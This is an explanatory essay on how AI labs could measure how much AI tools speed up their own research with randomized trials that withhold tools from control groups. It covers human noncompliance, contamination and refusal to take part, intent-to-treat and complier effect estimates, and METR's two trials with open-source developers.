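# Noncompliance and the cost of withholding AI tools from control groups in competitive AI labs

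## Why a lab would keep AI tools from some of its researchers

An AI lab can measure how much its AI tools speed up its own research by having randomly chosen researchers work without the tools for a while and comparing their results with those of colleagues who keep them. The people, teams or tasks that go without the tools are the control group, and those given the tools are the treatment group, whether or not anyone uses them. At the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers already work with AI every day, so a control group would have to give up tools it already uses. Experimenters call this a holdout group, meaning a control group inside a working organisation that goes without a tool colleagues already have.

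The comparison depends on one group using AI and the other working without it. Researchers may use AI when they are assigned to work without it, or not use it when they are given access to it, and statisticians call both noncompliance. Some people refuse to take part. The lab also gets less research from the people it asks to work without AI.

### What the measurement is for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes AI research as a cycle that runs from choosing ideas, through designing experiments (where much of the coding happens), to running them and analysing the results. A tool can make the coding much faster without speeding up the choice of ideas. The measure that matters is therefore the factor by which the tool raises a researcher's total useful output. Experiments that measure how access to AI changes human performance are called uplift studies.

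Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power, both for testing ideas and for training the finished model. Kwa (2026), of the independent evaluation group METR, calculates that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of a lab's research and development. The calculation borrows an assumption that research speed grows with labour raised to the power 0.55. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that they would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. Cotra uses a power of one half and also accounts for the share of progress that comes from bigger training runs, which better algorithms would have to make up for. Both figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured from researchers' work.

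The developer has the most immediate use for such a measurement, because it must decide how much to spend on AI tools and, as Chan and colleagues point out, whether human review is keeping pace with what the tools produce. Outside evaluators want better evidence than a company's impression of itself. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the staff survey cited there gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. The public also has a stake, most clearly when a company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, as Anthropic's does.

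### Why counts and trends are not enough

The easiest evidence to collect is a count of merged code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated what this could imply for research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power equal to its share and multiplies the results. Under these assumptions, eight times the code yields 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8, times the research.

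That holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. A version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code then gives a gain in research output of roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for browsing a project's task list, which adds lines but not much research. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above two, but the estimate rests on assumptions about what the same people would have done without AI, which can't be measured by counting code.

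More detailed usage data have the same gap. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put an upper bound on productivity gains. That bound is useful, but the actual gains could be much smaller. Comparing heavy users of AI with light ones doesn't help either, because people who take up a new tool early tend to be more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

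METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the survey asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both sets of answers may be too high, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points.

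Before-and-after comparisons seem firmer because they start from results, but they can mix the effect of AI tools with that of other changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on such a comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But labs also use compute to run experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Use of the tools and experimental compute would then have risen together, and the trend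 alone cannot separate their effects. After allowing for the growth in experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

### Random assignment by task, by person and by team

None of this evidence shows what the same people would have done without the tools in the same weeks. Nobody can observe that directly, because each piece of work gets done once, with AI or without. A lab can estimate it by using a lottery to decide who goes without. Strong and weak researchers, enthusiasts and sceptics, and easy and hard projects should then end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions, and a bigger compute budget would affect both groups as well. If the group averages still differ by more than luck would explain, the assignment is the likely cause.

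*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for uplift studies, calls random assignment the only credible method for estimating the causal effect of making AI available. That is slightly overstated, since the guidelines also accept other designs when a trial is not feasible, as long as researchers spell out their assumptions. But the phrase "making AI available" is precise, because random assignment only determines who is given access. The effect of using the tool differs from the effect of having access when people don't follow their assignment.

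A lab can randomize by task. In a trial that METR began in August 2025, open-source developers described each task they planned to do, and a random draw then allowed or forbade AI for it. METR (2026) gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Each developer can contribute tasks to both groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out and a modest number of people can be enough. The drawback is that developers know before they submit a task that they may have to do it without AI.

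Assignment by person removes that temptation if everyone gets the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, then gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Each participant's skill affects only one side of the comparison, which makes the estimate noisier for the same number of people. Someone willing to do half their tasks by hand may also refuse to do all of them that way, and METR expects refusals to get worse under a design that gives each person AI for everything or for nothing.

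Assigning AI tools by team suits work that colleagues share. A lab with 40 research teams might randomly choose 20 to receive a new coding agent and leave the other 20 without it. If it chose individuals instead, researchers without the agent would soon be using scripts that teammates had made with it. Assigning whole teams keeps more of this sharing within each group, but it makes the results less precise because teammates' results resemble each other. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. With 200 researchers in teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the trial is about as informative as one with 111 unconnected people.

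### How people depart from the plan

Researchers in the control group may use the withheld tool anyway, or a close substitute, which is called contamination. A researcher who has lost access to the lab's coding agent can easily ask a public chatbot instead. The two groups then work more alike than the plan intended, and the measured difference between them shrinks. Something similar happens without any rule-breaking when a control researcher benefits from a colleague's AI-written code. Experimenters call this spillover.

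Researchers assigned the tool may ignore it or use it for only a small part of their work, which also shrinks the difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks.

The lab can partly correct for control-group researchers who use AI and for researchers with access who don't, because both problems arise after the lottery. It still has the original assignments and everyone's results, and activity logs can show who used which tools. It can compare the groups as originally assigned or, under further assumptions, estimate AI's effect on researchers who would use it if given access and go without it otherwise.

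No such repair exists when people or tasks never enter the study. In METR's second trial, a growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, of which 60 take ten hours by hand and eight with AI, while the other 40 take twenty hours by hand and two with AI. Over all 100, AI cuts the average from 14 hours to 5.6, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If the developers hold back the 40 tasks they would hate to do by hand, the average falls only from ten hours to eight, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Even with perfect random assignment and full compliance, that result would be right for the 60 tasks in the trial but wrong for the developers' work as a whole.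 The experimenters cannot correct it from the trial's results, which don't cover the missing tasks. They can use a survey to learn which way the error probably runs, but hardly how large it is.

People also drop out midway or leave control tasks unfinished. One developer in the METR trial completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the hardest control tasks, the control average covers only the easier ones, and the tool looks less useful than it is. The guidelines give the opposite direction for the bias in a similar case, where struggling control participants quit, but this seems to be a mistake, because the participants who stay are more skilled and their good results narrow the gap between the groups. The lab cannot recover the missing results, but in this case it knows which ones are missing and from which group, so it can check how far the estimate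 would move under different guesses about them.

Researchers in the control group can also distort the comparison while following every rule, and records of tool use would not reveal it. Some get discouraged when they see colleagues with better tools and work less hard, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Others work harder to prove that they can keep up, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

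Withholding AI reduces the lab's research output, because researchers in the control group get less done during the trial. It also damages goodwill, because people resent losing tools they have come to rely on. Both problems tend to get worse as the tools improve. METR notes in its survey report that trials may therefore become more expensive, as finishing a task without AI takes more and more extra effort.

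## What can be estimated when people do not follow their assignment

When some researchers depart from their assignment, a lab can still calculate two useful averages, and both rely on the original lottery.

The intent-to-treat effect is the average output of everyone the lottery assigned to the treatment group minus that of everyone it assigned to the control group, whether or not they used the tool. The complier effect is the average effect of using the tool among compliers, the people who would use it if assigned to the treatment group and would not if assigned to the control group. Economists usually call this the local average treatment effect, and medical statisticians often call it the complier average causal effect.

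### Deriving the complier effect

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that a trial with noncompliance can still yield the average effect of a treatment for one part of the population. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) restated the result by sorting people into four types, which Imbens (2014) explains in *Instrumental Variables*. A person's type depends on what they would do if assigned the tool and what they would do if assigned to go without it. Always-users would use the tool in both cases and never-users in neither. Compliers would follow their assignment, and defiers would do the opposite. The derivation assumes there are no defiers.

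Moving an always-user from the control group to the treatment group changes nothing, because that person uses the tool either way. The same goes for a never-user. If assignment affects output only by changing who uses the tool, the whole difference between the groups must come from the compliers:

intent-to-treat effect = (share of always-users × 0) + (share of compliers × complier effect) + (share of never-users × 0)

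The lab cannot tell exactly who the compliers are. A control researcher who works without AI could be a complier or a never-user, and a treated researcher who works with it could be a complier or an always-user. But the lab can work out how many compliers there are. In the control group only always-users use the tool, while in the treatment group always-users and compliers both do. The lottery spreads the types evenly, so subtracting the control group's share of users from the treatment group's leaves the share of compliers. That difference is the compliance gap, and therefore

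complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ compliance gap

In a hypothetical lab, 30% of researchers are always-users, 50% are compliers and 20% are never-users. Each researcher would complete 10 experiments a month without AI. With AI, always-users would complete 16 and compliers would complete 14.

| Type | Share of researchers | Output in the treatment group | Output in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
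| Always-users | 30% | 16 | 16 |
| Compliers | 50% | 14 | 10 |
| Never-users | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Group average | | 13.8 | 11.8 |

The intent-to-treat effect is 13.8 − 11.8 = 2 experiments a month. In the treatment group, 80% of people use AI, compared with 30% in the control group, so the compliance gap is 50 percentage points. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives a complier effect of 4, which matches the compliers' rise from 10 to 14.

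The lab can also recover the compliers' average output with and without AI. Non-users in the treatment group are all never-users, and they average 10. Non-users in the control group include both compliers and never-users and also average 10, so compliers must average 10 without AI. The same comparison among users gives an average of 14 for compliers with AI. The lab can therefore report that AI raised the compliers' output by 40%, which is closer to the speed-up factor it set out to measure.

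### What AI adds to the lab as a whole

AI adds 3.8 experiments to the lab's average, not 2 or 4. Everyone would complete 10 experiments without AI, and the average is 13.8 when everyone has access. The intent-to-treat effect misses 1.8 of this gain because always-users, who are 30% of the lab and gain six experiments each, kept using AI in the control group. The trial has no data on always-users working without AI or never-users working with it, so, as Imbens points out, any estimate for either group has to come from extrapolation.

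If the lab makes some assumptions, it can at least put limits on AI's effect. Always-users average 16 experiments with AI, which the lab can observe because they are the only users in the control group. Suppose the lab is confident that they would complete at least eight experiments without AI and that AI doesn't slow them down. AI then adds between zero and eight experiments per always-user, and between 2 and 4.4 for the average researcher. Such limits can be too wide to be useful. Imbens reanalyses a flu trial in which doctors received letters encouraging them to vaccinate patients, and only about 12% of the patients were compliers. The limits on the vaccine's effect across all patients ran from a 24-percentage-point fall in the chance of a hospital visit to a 64-percentage-point rise.

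Better enforcement would help more than any calculation. If the lab could keep always-users in the control group from using AI, they would count as compliers in that trial. The control average would drop to 10, the intent-to-treat effect would rise to 3.8, and the complier effect would rise to 3.8 ÷ 0.8 = 4.75. Contamination dilutes the comparison and also removes the rule-breakers' gains from both estimates, and these may well be the people who gain most from AI.

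### Why leaving out the rule-breakers misleads

A per-protocol analysis drops everyone who departed from their assignment. Here it would compare users in the treatment group, who average 14.75, with non-users in the control group, who average 10, a difference of 4.75. An as-treated analysis compares all users with all non-users, whichever group the lottery put them in. With two groups of equal size, that difference is about 5.1.

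Both figures exceed the complier effect because always-users appear only in the group that used AI. The 4.75 figure equals the average gain among everyone who uses AI when they have access to it, but only because every researcher in the example completes 10 experiments without AI.

Suppose instead that always-users are stronger researchers, who would complete 13 experiments without AI and 19 with it. They still gain six experiments from AI, but the per-protocol difference rises to about 5.9. The intent-to-treat effect remains 2 and the complier effect remains 4, because the always-users' extra skill raises both group averages equally. The per-protocol difference can also be too low. It would fall to about 3.6 if the never-users were experts who completed 14 experiments without AI and the always-users would again complete 10 without it.

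The lab cannot check which of these cases it is in. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) compared the methods on simulated trials, where the true effect was known. The simulations were modelled on a real trial of a breathing device for pregnant women with sleep apnoea. When each participant either used the treatment or did not, dividing by the compliance gap always recovered the complier effect without bias. The per-protocol analysis did so only under particular conditions, such as random noncompliance, and researchers who refuse to give up their coding agents are unlikely to be a random selection.

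### A trial in which 17% used the chatbot

The two estimates can be far apart when few people take up a tool. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial in 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients who booked an appointment online had an even chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot and a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it before their visit. Patients in the treatment group used the chatbot before 998 of their 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. The control group could not use it without the link, so the trial had no always-users and the compliance gap was 17.1 percentage points.

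The chatbot usually warned about medication and almost always recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Offering it lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot when offered it, prescriptions fell by an estimated 27 points and testing rose by 16.1 points. Chen and colleagues describe these effects as roughly five times the intent-to-treat effects, but 27 divided by 4.6 is closer to six, which is consistent with the 17.1% gap in chatbot use.

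The 4.6-point figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to send out such links, because most patients will ignore the link, while the 27-point figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a conversation with the chatbot affects a consultation. Neither is an estimate of what would happen if the other 83% also used the chatbot, because the patients who used it were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and may have responded differently from the way the rest would.

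The larger figure is also valid only if the link and the message had no effect on patients who ignored the chatbot. If the message alone made those patients think harder about their treatment and lowered their prescription rate by one point, the chatbot's effect on its users would be about 22 points instead of 27. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but when take-up is low, a small side effect of assignment can change the complier effect a great deal.

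### How the assumptions can fail inside a lab

These assumptions are harder to meet in an AI lab than in a hospital. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the compliance gap also magnifies any error in that effect, so a gap of 50 percentage points doubles the error.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects output only through use of the tool. Imbens describes it as the most critical of the assumptions and typically the most controversial. A lottery doesn't guarantee it, and Imbens and Angrist note that the data cannot confirm it, so people have to argue for it case by case. It would fail if losing AI demoralised control researchers. If each of them ran half an experiment fewer a month as a result, the control average would fall from 11.8 to 11.3. The intent-to-treat effect would rise to 2.5 and the complier effect to 5, although using AI would still add only 4.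 If control researchers instead worked harder to prove a point, both estimates would fall.

Sisti, McCreedy and Gutman (2025), in *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials*, consider the same danger in a trial of personalised music for nursing-home residents with dementia. They expected little trouble, partly because the residents were unlikely to stay aware of being in a trial. That reason does not apply to AI researchers, who will notice throughout the working day that they have lost their coding agent.

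Always-users can also violate the assumption if the AI they use in the control group is worse than the lab's own. Suppose they use a public chatbot and complete 14 experiments instead of 16. The control average drops to 11.2, the intent-to-treat effect rises to 2.6 and the complier effect rises to 5.2. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple examples to show that the assumption is likely to fail among always-users and never-users in some common situations. The lab can avoid this particular failure by counting only the coding agent as the tool. People who turn to a chatbot in the control group are then compliers, and the gap in use between the groups is 80 points. Dividing 2.6 by 0.8 gives 3.25, which is a sound estimate of what the agent adds over whatever those researchers would otherwise use, but not of the effect of AI compared with no AI.

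The derivation also assumes that there are no defiers. One could imagine a researcher who dislikes having the agent's sessions logged and so works by hand in the treatment group, but who quietly opens a private chatbot in the control group to keep up with colleagues. With defiers present, dividing by the compliance gap gives a weighted difference between two effects:

(share of compliers × effect on compliers − share of defiers × effect on defiers) ÷ (share of compliers − share of defiers)

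If 50% of researchers were compliers who gained four experiments and 20% were defiers who gained 10, the intent-to-treat effect would be zero even though AI helped everyone who used it. Imbens and Angrist raised this possibility in their original paper, and de Chaisemartin (2017) warns that the weighted difference could be a very misleading measure of the treatment's effect. But a few defiers change the estimate only slightly. With 50% compliers gaining four and 2% defiers gaining six, the estimated effect on compliers would be 3.9 instead of 4.

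Defiers are probably rare when people decide for themselves whether to use a tool. For that reason, Imbens and Angrist find it plausible that a medical trial has no defiers among its patients. They doubt this assumption where two officials screen applicants, because the stricter official may accept someone the more lenient one would have rejected. A lab would create the same problem if one manager controlled access in the treatment group and another granted exemptions in the control group.

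Spillover would also distort the result. If colleagues' AI-written code lets every control researcher complete 0.6 more experiments a month, the intent-to-treat effect shrinks to 1.4 and the complier effect to 2.8. The comparison then measures the advantage of having the agent over working beside people who have it. Some control researchers might instead lose time reviewing the extra code, which would raise the estimates.

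To check for this kind of spillover in the hospital trial, Chen and colleagues first divided 179 doctors by lottery into 117 whose patients could receive the link and 62 whose patients never could. If doctors in the first group had changed their habits after meeting patients who had used the chatbot, their other patients would also have received fewer prescriptions than the patients of the second group. Chen and colleagues found no such difference. But only about one visit in twelve to the first group involved the chatbot, so this is weak reassurance for a lab where most people use AI. A lab could copy the design by keeping some teams entirely without the tool and comparing them with control researchers in mixed teams.

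### When use is a matter of amount

The derivation treats each person as either a user or a non-user, but most researchers would use a coding agent for only some of their work. In the music trial, 71% of residents in the treated nursing homes listened at least once, and the median listening time was 22.1 minutes a day instead of the planned 30. Whether a resident who listened for ten minutes counts as a user depends on the threshold the analyst chooses.

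The estimate can change greatly depending on the cutoff for counting someone as an AI user. Suppose each tenth of a researcher's work done with AI adds half an experiment a month. In the treatment group, half the people do 90% of their work with AI and the other half do 60%. Everyone in the control group does 30% of their work with AI. The treatment group then gains an average of 3.75 experiments a month and the control group gains 1.5, so the intent-to-treat effect is 2.25 experiments a month.

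If the lab counts someone as a user only above 80% of work, half the treatment group are users and nobody in the control group is. The compliance gap is 50 points and the estimated complier effect is 4.5 experiments. But the people who crossed the line went from 30% to 90%, which added only three experiments. The estimate is too high because it also includes the gains of colleagues who went from 30% to 60% and are not counted as users. With the line at 50% of work, everyone in the treatment group is a user and the estimate is 2.25. If any use at all counts, everyone in both groups is a user, so the gap is zero and the lab cannot estimate the effect.

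The lab could instead divide by the difference in the average amount of use, which is 75% − 30% = 45 points. That gives a gain of five experiments for moving from no AI to AI for everything, which is correct in this example because each additional tenth of the work done with AI adds the same amount. Real gains are unlikely to be this even, because researchers presumably use AI first where it helps most. Since the control group already does 30% of its work with AI, the lab can't use the trial to estimate the value of that first 30%.

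Statisticians have no general fix for partial use. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a research network that supports field experiments, explains that partial use creates more types of participant and biases the usual calculation of the complier effect. In simulations by Papazoglou and colleagues, dividing by the gap no longer had a clear advantage when use was partial. It had less bias than the per-protocol analysis in some cases and more in others, depending on whether the participants who departed from the plan always received the treatment or never did.

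*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording partial use on a continuous scale as well as setting a threshold. A lab that did so could show how the complier effect changes as the threshold changes. It would still have to decide how to measure use, because hours with the agent open, tasks completed with its help and lines of code it wrote can rank the same researchers differently, and a single instruction may start a whole night of work by the agent.

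### Why a smaller gap needs a much larger trial

Noncompliance also makes a trial less precise. Suppose the effect on compliers stays at four experiments while the compliance gap falls from 100 percentage points to 50. The difference between the group averages then falls from four experiments to two. To detect the smaller difference equally well, the lab needs to halve the random error, which takes four times as many people because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

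The usual rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of output)² ÷ (compliance gap × complier effect)²

If researchers' monthly output has a standard deviation of five experiments, a trial with perfect compliance needs about 25 people in each group. A gap of 50 points raises that number to 100, and a gap of 25 points to 400. Assigning whole teams, as in the earlier example, would raise the 100 to 180. A gap of 17.1 points, as in the hospital trial, requires about 34 times as many people as full compliance. The hospital trial had 11,666 completed visits to analyse, but a lab's sample is limited to the researchers it employs.

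Dividing by the gap enlarges the error along with the effect, so it doesn't recover the lost precision. According to EGAP, the standard error of the complier effect is roughly that of the intent-to-treat effect divided by the share of compliers. In the flu trial, the letters lowered the chance of a hospital visit by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. The estimated effect of the vaccine on compliers was a fall of 12.5 points, with a standard error of 9. The second estimate is much larger, but the evidence that it differs from zero is no stronger.

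A careful planner would allow for somewhat more people than the simple rule predicts, because the lab has to estimate the compliance gap as well as the difference in output. For an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, EGAP's guide gives a worst-case sample size of about 907 people if 80% are compliers and 1,688 if 60% are, which is a slightly steeper rise than under the simple rule.

### Which estimate a lab needs

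The intent-to-treat effect is the safer of the two. It doesn't require deciding who counts as a user, and it remains valid when there are defiers. It also suits many practical decisions, because a lab that buys a tool can offer it but usually cannot make people use it well. If the lab in the example cancelled its coding agent and always-users switched to something equally good, it would lose two experiments per researcher.

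The intent-to-treat effect is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the lab's research. The lab would lose 3.8 experiments per researcher if there were no AI, and the intent-to-treat effect falls further below this as more of the control group uses AI. With a compliance gap of 10 percentage points and a complier effect of 4 experiments, it would be only 0.4 experiments per researcher. Someone who saw only that number could easily conclude that the agent was useless, even though the trial had barely changed who used AI. Similarly, the music trial found no significant effect on agitated behaviour, and Sisti and colleagues think limited listening may partly explain the result.

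The complier effect corrects for this dilution, but some economists and statisticians have questioned whether it is worth knowing. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE", the local average treatment effect, which is another name for the complier effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl asked whether researchers study compliers out of real interest or because theirs is the only effect they can calculate. Imbens largely concedes that researchers can calculate only this effect, and argues that this is a good enough reason to study it. If a trial had enrolled only men, he writes, its researchers should report the result for men and admit that it may not hold for women.

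The reply is fair up to a point, but the complier effect leaves out always-users, who in a lab may be the researchers whom AI has sped up most. The group of compliers also changes with the tool and with the rules of the trial. As an agent improves, some people who would once have given it up for a month will refuse to, and they become always-users. The complier effect could then fall from one year to the next even if AI became more useful to every researcher, because the keenest users were no longer compliers.

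EGAP suggests a partial check on how far the result might extend to people other than compliers. The lab can compare compliers with always-users when both use the tool, and with never-users when neither does. In the example, compliers and never-users both complete 10 experiments without AI, but with AI, compliers complete 14 and always-users complete 16. The lab cannot tell whether always-users gain more from AI or were better researchers to start with, but because the two groups differ, it should be wary of applying the compliers' figure to always-users.

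*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the intent-to-treat effect as the main analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check. "Sensitivity check" is an odd label, because such a check normally tests whether a result survives a change of method, whereas here 2 and 4 are both correct and neither casts doubt on the other. The guidelines' glossary better describes the two effects as answers to different questions, which researchers should report separately. However, it also equates compliers with the people who actually used the AI system. That was true at the hospital, where nobody in the control group could open the chatbot, but it is not true in the example lab, where people who use AI when they have access to it gain 4.75 experiments on average and compliers gain 4.

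A lab should therefore report both estimates and define use before it sees the results. The guidelines warn that researchers who leave such choices open can pick whichever number they like best. The lab should also publish the share of people who used AI in each group, not only the difference between the shares. A difference of 50 points could mean 50% against zero or 95% against 45%. In the second case, almost half the lab are always-users, and neither estimate includes AI's effect on them. Both estimates also leave out anyone who refused to join the trial.

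## METR's two developer trials: from a working control group to one people refused

METR has run two randomized trials to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, developers nearly always worked without AI when assigned to do so. In the second, which began in August 2025, a growing share of developers would not accept that condition, and many who joined kept some of their tasks out of the trial. METR had also cut pay by two-thirds, so better AI tools are not the only possible explanation for the change.

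### How the early-2025 trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The developers listed their tasks in advance, splitting up those longer than about two hours where they could, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

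On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. On the other tasks, which formed the control group, developers could use search engines but not chatbots, agents or autocomplete based on language models. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code.

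They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. That overstates the difference, because the coin had happened to put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. Developers had expected those to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression, which compares tasks of the same expected length:

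log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + random error

The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

### Slower work that felt faster

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed their time had fallen by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists predicted an average cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

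The screen recordings suggest how people could lose time without noticing. METR labelled what developers were doing, moment by moment, on 74 tasks. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for and checking output, and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.

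Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. People may want to keep a tool that makes their work more pleasant even if it saves no time, so refusing to work without AI is weak evidence of how much faster AI makes someone.

Developers misjudged AI's average effect, but they could tell roughly which tasks suited it. They lost less time on tasks where they had expected AI to help more, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected to save at least a third of their time.

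Some people have proposed measuring the acceleration of AI research by asking researchers how much faster they work. Joel Becker, who led the trial with Nate Rush, discussed its lesson for AI companies in an interview with McKenzie, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. He thinks such answers deserve little trust. He did not say they are systematically too high, which is sensible given that only 16 people took part in the trial.

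A single person's results are even less informative. Ruben Bloom, who took part, reported in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the estimate for his own tasks ranged from a severe slowdown to a 40% speed-up, so he could not tell from the trial whether his own impression had been wrong.

### How well the control condition held

METR checked compliance by reviewing and labelling 143 hours of video, or 29% of all the time developers spent working. Developers used AI in three of the 54 recordings of tasks where AI was disallowed, or about 6%, and at least one of these cases seemed to be an accident. In about 16% of the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers gave no instructions to an AI model, though they often had AI autocomplete switched on. They therefore rarely worked entirely without AI when they were free to use it.

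If these recordings are typical, developers prompted AI on 84% of allowed tasks and 6% of disallowed ones, a gap of 78 percentage points. Dividing β by 0.78 raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 25% for tasks where permission determined whether the developer prompted AI. This correction is rough, because the reviewers started with shorter recordings and because three cases out of 54 are compatible with a true rate of AI use on disallowed tasks anywhere from about 1% to 15%. But even a rate of 15% would raise the slowdown only to about 29%. Contamination therefore does not explain the surprising result, since correcting for it makes the slowdown larger.

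The 6% figure leaves out the developer who broke the rule most. METR stopped collecting work from this developer, who had used AI on many disallowed tasks, and excluded all of their tasks from the results. This is less harmful than a per-protocol analysis, which would have dropped only the disallowed tasks on which the developer used AI. Excluding all of the developer's tasks removes data from both groups, so the groups remain comparable. But the developer was close to being an always-user, and the 19% figure does not cover such people.

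METR had asked developers to finish every task, whether or not it was randomly assigned to allow AI. They left unfinished seven tasks that disallowed AI and six that allowed it. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately abandoned another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard. They told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

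Several other checks also left the slowdown in place:

- **Time records.** When Becker and colleagues measured time from the recordings instead of the developers' reports, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from the reports on the same tasks.
- **Choice of editor.** Some developers switched to Cursor only when AI was allowed, and an unfamiliar editor could have slowed them down by itself. That would have broken the exclusion restriction, since the assignment would have affected their speed without any use of AI. Among those who used similar editors throughout, the slowdown was 24%.
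- **Review time.** For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial, METR had to fill in the time for later corrections. It tried adding an hour to one group's missing values and nothing to the other's, and then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.
- **Learning.** Leaving out as many as the first eight AI-allowed tasks of each developer made little difference, so a brief struggle with a new tool does not explain the result.

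None of these checks covers tasks that developers never submitted. Bloom held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks fitted the trial better, although he thought AI might have helped more with the large ones. Nobody objected during recruitment to working without AI, but another participant told METR afterwards that they would probably not join a future trial because they did not want to do half their work that way. METR reported this participant's comment in a footnote to a revised version of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, where it also acknowledged that heavy users of AI might have stayed away.

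### What the second trial measured

During 2025, many open-source developers began to use coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task after one instruction. METR's second trial collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 projects. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published these estimates:

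| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
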